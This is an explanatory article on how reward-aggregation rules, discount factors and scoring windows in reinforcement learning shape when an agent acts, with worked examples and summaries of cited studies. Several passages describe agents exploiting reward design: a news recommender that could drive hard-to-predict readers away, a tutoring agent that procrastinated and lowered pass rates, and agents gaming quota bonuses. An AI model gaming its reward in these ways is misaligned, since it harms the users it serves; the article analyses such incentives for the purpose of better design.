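# How combining rewards and scores over time shapes when an agent acts

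## What it means to combine rewards over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A delivery robot may get a reward for every parcel, while a chess program may get only one, at the end of the game. Training compares ways of behaving by a single number for the whole run, so the designer has to choose a rule for combining the rewards. The rule may add them up, average them, keep only the highest or count only the last. This choice affects whether the agent does better by taking a small reward at once or waiting for a larger one, even when the available rewards are the same. The organisers of forecasting tournaments and AI benchmarks face the same choice when they turn a series of scores into a ranking.

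### The basic terms

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a single number, possibly zero or negative) and moves to a new state. The agent chooses its action in each state by a rule called its *policy*, and it learns by changing that rule. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the action might be a turn of the wheels, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel that reaches the right shelf. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the reward might be a user's rating.

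An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. Episodes can vary in length. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, gives the example of a chat, whose length depends on what the chatbot does and how the user responds. If the number of steps is known in advance, the task is a finite-horizon problem. Some tasks, such as balancing the load on a power grid, have no natural end, and for these the overview replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward per step.

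The *return* is the single number that an *aggregation rule* produces from a sequence of rewards, and the agent is trained to increase it. The word applies to the output of any rule, though most textbooks use it only for a sum. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The *value* of a state is therefore the expected, or average, return from that state onwards if the agent follows a given policy. A chess position can have a high value under an expert's policy and a low one under a beginner's.

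Value estimates let an agent learn before an episode ends. If the return is a sum, it equals the current reward plus the return from the next step on. A learner can therefore add the reward it just received to its estimate of the next state's value and use the total in place of the return it has not yet seen, which is called *bootstrapping*. For example, a chess program that has just lost its queen can lower its estimate of the previous position without waiting for the game to end.

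### The rules, and one example

For example, an agent might have three plans to choose from in a six-step task. Early gives a reward of 5 at the first step and nothing afterwards (5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Steady gives 1 at every step (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Late gives nothing until the last step, then 7 (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7). The table shows each plan's return under the common rules. In the table, r₁ to rₙ are the rewards at steps 1 to n, and the highest return is in bold.

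| Rule | Formula | Early | Steady | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ | 5 | 6 | **7** |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ | **5** | 4.69 | 4.13 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.95 | r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ | 5 | 5.30 | **5.42** |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n | 0.83 | 1 | **1.17** |
| Maximum | max{r₁, r₂, …, rₙ} | 5 | 1 | **7** |
| Minimum | min{r₁, r₂, …, rₙ} | 0 | **1** | 0 |
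| Final score | rₙ | 0 | 1 | **7** |
| Sum of the first three steps | r₁ + r₂ + r₃ | **5** | 3 | 0 |

The plans are the same in every row, yet each ranks first in at least one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* with three paths through a toy environment, whose ranking depends on whether one takes the sum, mean or maximum of the rewards. They also train agents that behave differently under different rules, and they list practical reasons to use something other than the sum. A drug-discovery program looks for the single best compound, so its designers care about the maximum. Designers of self-driving cars may care most about the worst outcome, and a network is only as fast as its bottleneck, so the minimum suits both cases.

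The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, Late's reward of 7, which arrives after five steps, shrinks to 7 × 0.9⁵ = 4.13, and Early has the highest return, at 5. At γ = 0.95, Late's reward shrinks only to 5.42, and Late has the highest return. Between roughly 0.927 and 0.942, Steady does best (at γ = 0.93 it gets 5.04, against 5 for Early and 4.87 for Late). The best plan under a discounted sum therefore depends on γ, and a change of a few hundredths can make any of the three the best.

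*Reinforcement Learning* describes two roles for the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite when a run never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. A designer who adds discounting only to keep the return finite therefore also gives more weight to sooner rewards. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts, and the agent is *myopic*. People also use the word more loosely for agents whose training counts only a short stretch of rewards.

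Discounting can also be combined with the other rules. Tang and colleagues define a discounted maximum, max{r₁, γr₂, …, γⁿ⁻¹rₙ}. With γ = 0.9, it reverses the plain maximum's ranking in the table, giving Early 5 and Late 4.13. The discounted minimum behaves oddly when rewards are positive, because discounting makes later rewards smaller. The last step therefore sets Steady's return at 0.59, even though the agent earned the same reward at every step.

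An agent can learn under many of these rules with much the same methods as under the sum, because it can compute them one reward at a time, working back from the end. The discounted sum is the present reward plus γ times the discounted sum of later rewards. The discounted maximum is the larger of the present reward and γ times the discounted maximum of later rewards. The mean needs two running numbers, a count and a total, with a division at the end. Tang and colleagues use this structure to extend bootstrapping beyond the sum. In their method, the learner estimates the running numbers for the next state and updates them with the reward it has just received.

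When rewards are random, rules other than the sum can give different results depending on whether expectations are taken before or after the rewards are combined. The order makes no difference for a sum. Suppose that each of two steps pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin. The expected reward at each step is 0.5, so the maximum of the expected rewards is also 0.5. The expected maximum is 0.75, because at least one toss succeeds three times out of four. A safe plan that pays 0.6 at both steps is therefore better than the coin tosses when judged by the maximum of expected rewards, but worse when judged by the expected maximum. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximising the best reward confused the two quantities and in effect optimised the maximum of expected rewards.

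### Three windows

A *window* is the stretch of time whose rewards or scores go into one number. When someone says an agent looks three steps ahead, they may mean the window used in the training objective, in updating the learner's estimates, or in scoring the finished agent. These windows can all differ within one experiment.

The training window is the span of steps that the return covers. If a designer trains on the sum of rewards from the first three steps, the return leaves out the 7 at the end of Late. Late then has a return of 0, the same as a plan with no reward, and longer training gives the agent no reason to prefer Late to that plan.

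The estimation window is the number of real rewards the learner collects before updating a value estimate. It can be a single step even when the training window covers the whole episode. Suppose an agent follows Late with no discounting and starts with an estimate of 0 for each of the six states along the way. After every step, it replaces the estimate for the state it just left with the reward it received plus the estimate for the state it reached. On the first run, only the sixth state's estimate changes, from 0 to 7. Each later run raises the estimate for the state one step earlier to 7, until the first state's estimate changes on the sixth run. Although each update used only one real reward, the first state's estimate now equals the total reward for all six steps. A learner that waited for the end of the episode and used the full return would have set all six estimates to 7 after one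 run.

The estimation window affects *credit assignment* (working out how much each action contributed to a later reward) and how long it takes. It doesn't change how the plans rank, as long as the estimates end up accurate. It is easy to confuse with the training window because a small code change can turn an estimation window into a training window. If an engineer stops each update after three rewards and replaces the estimate of the next state's value with zero, the update leaves out all rewards from the rest of the episode. The training window is then three steps long, but it moves with the agent, so Late is worth 0 from the first state and 7 from the fourth.

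The evaluation window is the span of steps that an outside judge scores. An agent trained on all six steps with γ = 0.95 learns to follow Late, but a judge who adds up only the first three steps scores it 0, below both alternatives. The opposite mismatch can arise when researchers train with discounting and then report the plain total for the episode, as they commonly do. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes Early, which has the highest discounted return, but the report shows 5 when 7 was available. Either result looks like a failure to learn unless one compares the training and evaluation windows.

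### Timing incentives

A *timing incentive* is an increase in the agent's return from doing the same thing earlier, later, faster or slower. We can isolate one by letting the agent choose which of six steps gives a reward of 5, with zero reward at the other five. Early and Late do not isolate one because they give different amounts of reward.

If an agent receives a single reward of 5 at one of six steps, the sum, the mean and the maximum each give the same return whichever step it is, so they create no timing incentive as long as the episode's length stays the same. The discounted sum with γ = 0.9 falls gradually with each step of delay, from 5 at the first step to 3.65 at the fourth and 2.95 at the sixth. A window of three steps acts as a deadline: the agent gets 5 for any of the first three steps and 0 after that, so it has no reason to hurry before the deadline. A final score counts only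 the last step, so the agent gets 5 if the reward comes then and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 0 in all six cases. The agent could raise it only by spreading the 5 across all six steps, which gives 0.83 per step if split evenly, so the minimum favours even rewards.

The strength of such an incentive depends on the numbers. *Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent with γ = 0.99 that gets a reward of 1 on reaching a goal. Arriving in 15 steps gives a discounted return of 0.86, and arriving in 17 gives 0.84. Other things being equal, the faster route is better, but only by about 2 per cent. If the slower route were even 3 per cent more likely to reach the goal (in relative terms), it would have the higher expected return. Other considerations can therefore outweigh an incentive to hurry, and a designer can calculate in advance whether they do.

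The rewards can also give an agent an incentive to finish sooner. If the agent receives a reward of -1 for every step before it reaches the goal, the undiscounted sum is higher for 15 steps than for 17. What an agent gains by its timing therefore depends on both the rewards and the rule for combining them.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An agent that would gain by waiting will not necessarily learn to wait. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define terms for this difference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, a study of learners that change the data they will later meet. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if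 the learner actually behaves that way.

One example is a system that recommends news and is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, the system could raise its accuracy by driving the rest away, so it has an incentive to do so. An algorithm may not detect this incentive if its training ignores who comes back the next day. A procedure that repeatedly copies the best-scoring of several recommenders may reveal it, since recommenders that happened to drive those readers away would score higher. Even then, the system may not act on the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people off, or because changing what the remaining readers like is an easier way to raise accuracy.

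The same distinctions apply to the three plans. If a judge scores the sum of all six steps, an incentive to hold out for Late is present, since 7 is the best score available. The incentive is hidden if training covers only the first three steps, and revealed if training is extended to all six. An agent that takes the 5 at the first step in every episode never discovers the 7, so it does not pursue it. The definition does not specify the window over which "performance" is measured, but the incentive depends on that window and would not exist if the judge summed only three steps.

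Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices. After cooperating, it gets ½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating again. After defecting, it gets −½ for defecting again and −1 for cooperating. Either way, cooperating rather than defecting lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating changes the return by −½ + γ, which is positive when γ is above ½. The researchers set γ to 0, so that the later benefit fell outside the training window, and tested whether the learner would defect, as this myopic objective implies. Their baseline learner almost always did, but adding an outer process that selected among many learners often restored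 cooperation.

The task is simple because, in a rich environment, an agent's behaviour alone does not show why it failed to exploit an incentive. The incentive may be hidden, but the agent may also lack capacity, have trained too briefly or have had bad luck. Hiding an incentive also does not prohibit the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues point out that the learner may still do the same thing for reasons unrelated to the reward it would bring.

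## Discounted, total and average reward: how each values delay

### The price of delay

Under a discounted sum, a reward of R that arrives k steps from now is worth γᵏR today, so waiting for it is better than taking a reward of r now only if γᵏR > r. Late gives a reward of 7 five steps after Early gives 5, so the two plans tie when 7γ⁵ = 5, or γ ≈ 0.935. Late is better if γ is higher than that, and Early is better if it is lower.

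By the same inequality, waiting k steps is worthwhile if k is below ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ). If waiting doubles the reward, the agent gains by waiting up to 6 steps at γ = 0.9, 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 692 steps at γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one per cent, can therefore make an agent wait about ten times as long. Only the ratio of the two rewards matters, so an agent that would wait 68 steps to turn 1 into 2 would wait just as long to turn 1,000 into 2,000.

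Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction, 1 − γ, so the agent's preferences stay stable as time passes. If both rewards move m steps further away, both values are multiplied by γᵐ and their order doesn't change. An agent that prefers Late to Early a hundred steps in advance still prefers Late when Early's reward of 5 is close.

How much a delay reduces a reward's weight also depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.99, a robot that acts ten times a second gives a reward ten seconds away 37 per cent of its full weight, while a program that acts once a minute gives that weight to a reward 100 minutes away. A designer who halves the step length has to replace γ with its square root (0.995 in place of 0.99) to keep the discount per second the same.

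### The effective horizon

People often summarise a discount factor γ by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ). This is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it equals the discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, that return is 100. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, treat 1/(1−γ) as the timescale beyond which a discounted agent fails to optimise its behaviour.

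The discount factor γ can also represent the chance that a run continues after each step. The run then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, and its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return of the same run if it never ended. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore suits a machine with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently at each step.

Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away carry 37 per cent of the total weight. A reward of 200 that is 500 steps away keeps only 0.66 per cent of its value, but it is still worth 1.3 now, more than an immediate reward of 1. Discounting also reduces the value of rewards well inside the horizon, by about 40 per cent at 50 steps. A training window of 100 steps would instead give full weight to rewards inside it and none to those outside.

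### Costs that can wait

Discounting favors getting rewards sooner but incurring penalties later. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 5 lowers the return by 5 if it comes now and by only 1.74 if it comes ten steps later. An agent can therefore gain by putting off a penalty, even if the delay does nothing to reduce the penalty itself.

In some tasks, an agent maximizes its discounted return by putting off a cost for ever. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two ordinary states and an exit. Leaving takes two moves that cost 1 each, for a total of −2. After the first move, the agent can instead turn back, collect a reward of γ and start again. Each lap lowers the undiscounted total by 1 − γ, so if the agent circles for ever, its total falls without limit. But circling for ever has the best discounted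 return, −1, compared with −1 − γ for leaving directly.

As Yin and colleagues point out, this happens in their example no matter how close γ is to 1, but only because the reward for turning back is γ, so the task changes with the discount factor. If that reward stays at 0.9, circling scores higher only while γ is below about 0.966. A high enough γ would fix any one task of this kind, but the designer would have to know how high to set it.

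They also prove an upper bound on how much total return an agent can lose by training on the discounted sum. The part of the bound that does not shrink as training improves is proportional to 1 − γ times the length of the longest possible run, so the guarantee weakens as that length grows and disappears if a run can last for ever. One remedy they propose is to assign a value to the exit. In the circling task, a bonus of more than 1/γ on arrival makes leaving the better choice under discounting. Every finished run collects the same bonus, so the order of finished runs by total return does not change.

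A simulated classroom may show a milder version, in which an agent delays a loss of reward but still incurs it. In *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when to tutor simulated students. The program received a small reward at every step for the free time a student had left, and larger rewards at the end of the course for the student's grade and for a pass. Tutoring therefore reduced the reward immediately and raised it only at the exam. The program was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action. The researchers compared it with a fixed rule that tutored each student up to a set level of mastery, such as 85 per cent, and then stopped.

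They report that the DQN and other learning agents tended to collect the time rewards first, "procrastinating as much as possible", while the fixed rule tutored early. Fewer students passed with the DQN than with the fixed rule at every weight they tried for free time, including in these four settings from the basic one-concept course.

| Weight on free time | DQN: reward | DQN: pass rate | Fixed rule: reward | Fixed rule: pass rate |
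|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.947 | 99.0% | 0.945 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 98.4% | 1.003 | 99.4% |
| 0.02 | 1.067 | 97.7% | 1.067 | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.318 | 95.3% | 1.255 | 99.4% |

At the highest weight, the DQN earned more reward than the fixed rule but had a lower pass rate, so it was doing what the reward function rewarded. At most of the lower weights, it did no better than the rule on either reward or pass rate.

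Discounting could explain the procrastination, since it makes an hour of lost free time count for less the later it comes. But Jiang and colleagues give no discount factor and no figures for when the tutoring took place. An agent with no discounting might also wait, because some students reach the passing level through lectures alone, and tutoring them early would waste their time. The agent may also have struggled to connect early tutoring with a reward that came only at the end of the course. Separating these explanations would require training the same agent at several values of γ and recording when it holds tutoring sessions.

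### Total reward when only the result counts

Without discounting, an agent may have no reason to finish quickly. Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the end. A win in 20 moves and a win in 200 both give a return of 1. Once the program has a winning position, all moves that keep the win safe are equally good. It can shuffle its pieces back and forth without lowering its return, as long as it avoids a draw under the rules on repetition and lack of progress.

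The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, tried to reduce this kind of play by adding a *moves-left head*, an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much of the game remains. The original AlphaZero had no such output, as Haque and colleagues note in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021). In the release announcement, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), the developers say they hope to use the prediction to steer the search towards shorter wins and reduce "shuffling". They also planned to use it while generating training games, so that the network would learn to avoid such moves even without help during search. They don't name the win-or-lose reward as the cause, but one would expect shuffling if a slow win earns the same reward as a fast one.

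A discount would also have favoured shorter wins, but the engine might then have given up some certain wins for faster but riskier ones. At γ = 0.99 per move, a win after 20 moves is worth 0.82 and a win after 60 is worth 0.55. A line of play with a 70 per cent chance of winning in 20 moves, and that otherwise draws, would be worth 0.57, slightly more than a certain win in 60.

Leela's developers limited this trade-off. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the default bonus for a shorter win is at most 0.03, and it applies only when the engine's score for a position is above 0.80 or below −0.80. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, 0.03 equals a shift of 1.5 percentage points from losing to winning. Speed therefore has a small influence, and only in positions that are nearly decided. When the engine is losing, the bonus goes to longer games instead. Discounting would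 also favor longer games there, since a loss after 60 moves would be worth −0.55 and a loss after 20 would be worth −0.82.

### Average reward and the button

For a task that never ends, the average reward is the limit of the expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N as the number of steps N goes to infinity.

Suppose an agent gets no reward until it presses a button, and a reward of 1 per step for ever afterwards. If it waits d steps, its average reward over the first N steps is (N − d)/N, which approaches 1 as N grows, whatever the value of d. Under average reward, pressing now, pressing after a million steps and pressing with a probability of one in a thousand at each step are therefore equally good. Only an agent that never presses does worse, with an average of 0. Under discounting, the return is γᵈ/(1−γ), which is highest when d is 0. At γ = 0.99, the return is 100 for pressing at once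 and about 37 for waiting 100 steps.

A one-off reward or penalty also leaves the long-run average unchanged. If pressing the button carried a penalty of a million, the average would still be 1. If each of the three plans were followed by an endless run of zeros, all three would average 0. But delay does lower the average if it recurs. In an endless series of ten-step jobs, an agent that idles for ten steps before each job earns half as much reward per step as one that starts each job at once.

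For some goals this indifference is an advantage. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) studies *absolute liveness* goals, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. One such goal is for a robot to keep returning to its charging dock for ever. Adding a thousand idle steps at the start does not affect whether the robot meets this goal, so a score that ignores those steps fits it well. A person waiting for the robot would probably care about those steps, and would need a further rule to choose among policies with the same average.

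### Two ways to break the tie

One such rule uses the *bias* of a policy, which is the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the policy's long-run average reward. An agent that presses the button at once gets 1 at every step, so its average is 1 and its bias is 0. An agent that waits d steps gets 0 at each of those steps and 1 afterwards, so its average is still 1 but its bias is −d. A policy is *bias optimal* if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average reward, so the bias-optimal policy here is to press at once.

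Taking a reward sooner does not always increase the bias. Suppose an agent can take a single reward of 5 either now or in five steps, with no other rewards before or after. Both choices have an average reward of 0 and a bias of 5, because bias measures how much reward the agent gains or loses overall, regardless of when.

*Blackwell optimality* also breaks such ties. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it has the highest discounted return at every γ between that threshold and 1. Taking the 5 now is better than taking it later at every γ between 0 and 1, so taking it now is Blackwell optimal. Among the three plans from the six-step task, Late is Blackwell optimal, with a threshold of about 0.942.

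The table compares the criteria on three choices, assuming that the agent gets no other rewards.

| Criterion | An endless stream of 1s, starting now or in 100 steps | 5 now or 5 in five steps | 5 now or 7 in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Now | Now | Now |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | Now | Now | Later |
| Total | Both infinite | Tie | Later |
| Average | Tie | Tie | Tie |
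| Bias | Now | Tie | Later |
| Blackwell | Now | Now | Later |

The last three criteria are related. When γ is close to 1, the discounted return is roughly the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus the bias, plus terms that vanish as γ approaches 1. For a button pressed after 100 steps, the approximation at γ = 0.999 is 1,000 − 100 = 900, and the exact value is 905. As γ approaches 1, the average reward term outweighs the others. If two policies have the same average reward, their ranking depends on the bias, and if they also have the same bias, it depends on the vanishing terms. In a task with finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore also bias optimal and has the highest average reward.

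### The dispute over continuing tasks

Researchers disagree about whether discounting makes sense in *continuing tasks*, such as industrial process control, which run on without separate episodes. Kazemi and colleagues set out the case against it, drawing partly on a 2019 argument by Abhishek Naik and others. Naik and others argue that discounting in such tasks is not a proper optimisation problem once the learner uses *function approximation*, which means representing values or policies with something like a neural network because there are too many states to store an entry for each.

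The argument depends on how a learner ranks policies. If the learner stores a separate entry for every state, there is always a policy with the highest discounted return from every state. If it uses a network instead, a change that improves behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. One has a discounted return of 10 from the kitchen and 2 from the hall, and the other has 5 from the kitchen and 6 from the hall, so neither is better from both rooms. The designer could rank them by weighting each policy's returns by how often the agent starts in each room, but a task that never restarts has only one start, which is a poor basis for judging an endless run.

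An alternative is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. A policy's discounted return then equals its average reward divided by 1 − γ. Since 1 − γ is the same for every policy, policies rank by average reward, and the discount factor does not affect the ranking.

Discounting can be a way to reach a high average reward. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained agents on discounted rewards but judged them by average reward. They justify this with the known result that if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, any policy that is optimal under discounting also has the highest possible average reward.

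How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose that a repair lowers the reward by 100 now and raises it by 0.1 at every later step. The gains equal the loss after 1,000 steps, so an agent that maximises average reward would make the repair. The discounted gain is 0.1γ/(1−γ), which is 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999. Both are below 100, so a discounted agent would decline the repair at either value. To choose a suitable γ in advance, the designer would have to know the losses and gains that the agent is supposed to discover. Kazemi and colleagues count this as one of two main obstacles to using discounting as a substitute for average reward.

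The other obstacle is that learning tends to become less stable as γ approaches 1. The standard method updates value estimates repeatedly, and each full round of updates is guaranteed to multiply the largest error by at most γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an agent ten times as patient, but halving the error can then take 693 rounds instead of 69.

The differences between actions also become harder to detect as γ approaches 1. In the button task, pressing now is worth 1 more than pressing a step later for any γ, but the value of pressing now rises from 100 at γ = 0.99 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. To rank pressing now above waiting, a network therefore has to estimate values to within 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999.

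The two sides' claims are compatible. The result about γ close to 1 concerns the best of all possible policies in a finite task, while the objection concerns the best policy that a given network can represent. The objection seems right that discounted return doesn't determine which of the network's policies is best. In practice, one can treat γ as a setting of the learning method and pick the value that gives the highest measured average, roughly as Wan and colleagues do.

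Average-reward methods lack discounting's guarantee that updates shrink errors. They also typically assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent can break something beyond repair, its long-run average may depend on where it started or on one early accident, so a policy may not have a single average to rank it by.

### What happens when γ rises in practice

Wan and colleagues tested how a longer horizon affects performance on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots. In five of the tasks the robot was never reset, in five it was reset after events such as a fall, and in five the agent could choose when to reset. They trained four widely used algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) at γ = 0.99 and at γ = 0.999, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination. They compared the average reward over the last 10,000 steps, measured as improvement over an agent that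 acts at random.

A larger γ should bring the training objective closer to the average reward used to judge the agents. But performance fell in 53 of the 60 pairings of task and algorithm, though in a few by less than 1 per cent. Losses were largest, at 42 to 75 per cent, in the task of making a humanoid robot walk with resets after falls. These results suggest that the longer-horizon objective was harder to learn within the available steps, but they do not show that a shorter horizon describes the goal better.

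Swimmer, in which a snake-like robot has to move forward as fast as possible, was the main exception. Raising γ improved the result by 709 per cent for TD3, 685 per cent for SAC and 68 per cent for PPO, but worsened DDPG's by 89 per cent. Adamczyk and colleagues also found SAC's results on Swimmer very sensitive to γ. SAC could solve the task after careful tuning, but discounted methods are known to struggle there at the usual default of 0.99, which works reasonably well on most of the other tasks.

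*Reward centering*, introduced by Naik and colleagues in 2024, reduces the harm from a large γ. The learner keeps a running estimate of its average reward and subtracts it from every reward before updating its value estimates. This removes most of a constant, average reward divided by 1 − γ, that is otherwise part of every state's value. An agent that averages 5 per step has a constant of 500 at γ = 0.99 and 5,000 at γ = 0.999, and small errors in estimating it can hide the differences between states' values. In a continuing task, subtracting a fixed amount from every reward lowers the return of every policy equally, so centering makes learning easier without changing how much return the agent loses by waiting.

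Wan and colleagues tested centering in runs of 1 million steps on the same 15 tasks. It raised average reward over the whole of training by a mean of 158 per cent for SAC, 51 per cent for DDPG, 22 per cent for TD3 and 9 per cent for PPO. SAC's mean gain falls to about 7 per cent without Swimmer, where the gain was 2,273 per cent. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it ruined the performance of almost all the agents without centering. It did no harm to the centered agents. Even with centering, a γ of 0.999 led to notably worse results in many cases. Earlier tests on small tasks had found that with centering a larger γ mainly slowed learning, and that result did not fully carry over to these harder tasks.

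SAC rewards an agent for keeping some randomness in its actions as well as for doing the task. Adamczyk and colleagues dropped its discount factor and adapted it to maximise average reward. Their version estimates the average reward per step, including the bonus for randomness, and values each action by how much the rewards that follow it exceed that average. This value is a form of the bias, so the agent can still learn that it loses reward by waiting to press a button, even though the wait doesn't affect its long-run average.

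They report that the new algorithm outperformed three earlier average-reward methods on standard robot-control benchmarks. That comparison does not show whether average reward beats discounting, and Wan and colleagues did not test any average-reward algorithms. Some earlier studies that Adamczyk and colleagues review did compare the two approaches directly and found that average-reward methods performed better, especially on tasks with long horizons.

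## Rewards added up and paid once per window

Agents often receive one reward for a stretch of work instead of one for every step. A person may rate a one-minute clip of a self-driving car as a whole, because rating every turn of the wheel would take too long. A salesperson may get a bonus every quarter. The agent's return is still the sum of its rewards, but they arrive later and in larger amounts. This changes what the agent gains by timing its actions and makes it harder to tell which action led to the reward.

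### Payment dates and discounting

Suppose the designer splits the six-step task into two windows of three steps and gives the agent each window's total reward at the window's last step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 earned at step 1, 2 or 3 arrives at step 3 and is worth 0.81. A reward of 1 earned at step 4, 5 or 6 arrives at step 6 and is worth 0.59. The agent therefore loses nothing by delaying work from step 1 to step 3, though the same delay would reduce the reward's value by 19 per cent if rewards arrived immediately. Delaying one more step, to step 4, reduces the value by 27 per cent instead of the usual 10.

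Delaying a reward past the window boundary multiplies its value by γᴸ, where L is the length of the window. At γ = 0.99 and a window of 100 steps, work that slips one step past the boundary loses 63 per cent of its value. Penalties shrink by the same share, so an agent gains by delaying a penalty until just past the boundary, but not by delaying it within a window.

The table shows the discounted returns of the three plans at γ = 0.9 under different payment schedules.

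| Payment schedule | Early | Steady | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | **5** | 4.69 | 4.13 |
| Every three steps | 4.05 | **4.20** | 4.13 |
| Once, after six steps | 2.95 | 3.54 | **4.13** |

Each schedule makes a different plan the best, although γ and the rewards stay the same. Late's return never changes, because its reward already comes at a delivery time. Early loses the advantage of its early reward, which is held until a later delivery. With a single delivery at the end, discounting multiplies every plan's total by the same 0.59, so the plans rank as they would without discounting. If all episodes have the same length, delivering rewards only at the end in effect removes the preference for sooner rewards.

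Without discounting, the three plans earn 5, 6 and 7 under every schedule, so the choice of windows doesn't affect which policy is best. This holds only if each step belongs to exactly one window. If there are gaps between windows, rewards earned in the gaps don't count, and if windows overlap, rewards earned in the overlaps count twice. An agent could then gain by moving work out of the gaps and into the overlaps.

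### Quotas and bonuses

A bonus for reaching a target creates a timing incentive even without discounting. Suppose an agent earns 4 units of reward per window, and a window total of 5 or more adds a bonus of 2. At its usual pace, the agent gets 8 over two windows. If it moves one unit from the second window to the first, its totals are 5 and 3, and it gets 10 for the same amount of work. Delaying one unit from the first window to the second also earns the bonus. With γ = 0.9 and three-step windows, the discounted return is 7.44 for moving a unit earlier, 6.56 for delaying one, and 5.60 for the usual pace.

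An agent that can keep moving output forward from the next window gains more. In five windows it earns 20 units at its usual pace and gets no bonus. It could instead bring one unit forward from the second window, two from the third, three from the fourth and four from the fifth, each by a single window. Its totals are then 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, which earn four bonuses. The agent can gain even if rushing wastes some output. In the two-window case, it gains by rushing to reach 5 as long as it loses fewer than 2 units, the size of the bonus.

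If the bonus is the only reward, the agent has no reason to work once it has reached the target, or once the target is out of reach. It may also prefer a gamble. A plan that is certain to produce 4 units earns nothing, while one that produces 5 or 0 with equal chance earns half the bonus on average, despite averaging only 2.5 units.

To exploit a quota fully, the agent needs access to its running total and the time left in the window. If the quota is 5 units, a warehouse robot with 4 units and one step left should hurry, but a robot in the same position that already has 5 doesn't need to. If the designer leaves the running total out of the state, the robot can still learn a fixed rhythm, but it can't speed up specifically when one more unit would earn the bonus.

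Economists have studied the same incentive in salespeople and managers, who often have annual targets. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Paul Oyer (1998) compared manufacturers whose financial years end in different months, to separate the effect of the financial year from ordinary seasonal changes. Sales tended to be higher at the end of a firm's financial year and lower at the start. Staff may have shifted orders across the boundary, worked harder before it, or both. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1987) give a theoretical reason to avoid jumps in pay. In their model, a worker can adjust effort as results come in. Under certain assumptions about attitudes to risk, the best contract pays the same rate for every unit of the final total, so the worker gains nothing by moving a unit from one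 part of the period to another.

### Finding the action that earned the payment

Giving an agent only the total reward for each window makes credit assignment harder because the total mixes the effect of one action with everything else that happened in the window. Suppose a robot chooses an aisle once per window, and the better aisle raises the window's total by 0.5 on average. Each step also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so over L steps the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √L.

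To measure the effect, the robot can compare its average total over n windows using one aisle with its average total over n windows using the other. The standard error of the difference is √(2L/n), so the effect of 0.5 is twice the standard error when n = 32L. If the robot could see the reward for the relevant step alone, it would need 32 trials of each aisle. It needs 96 with a three-step window and 3,200 with a 100-step window.

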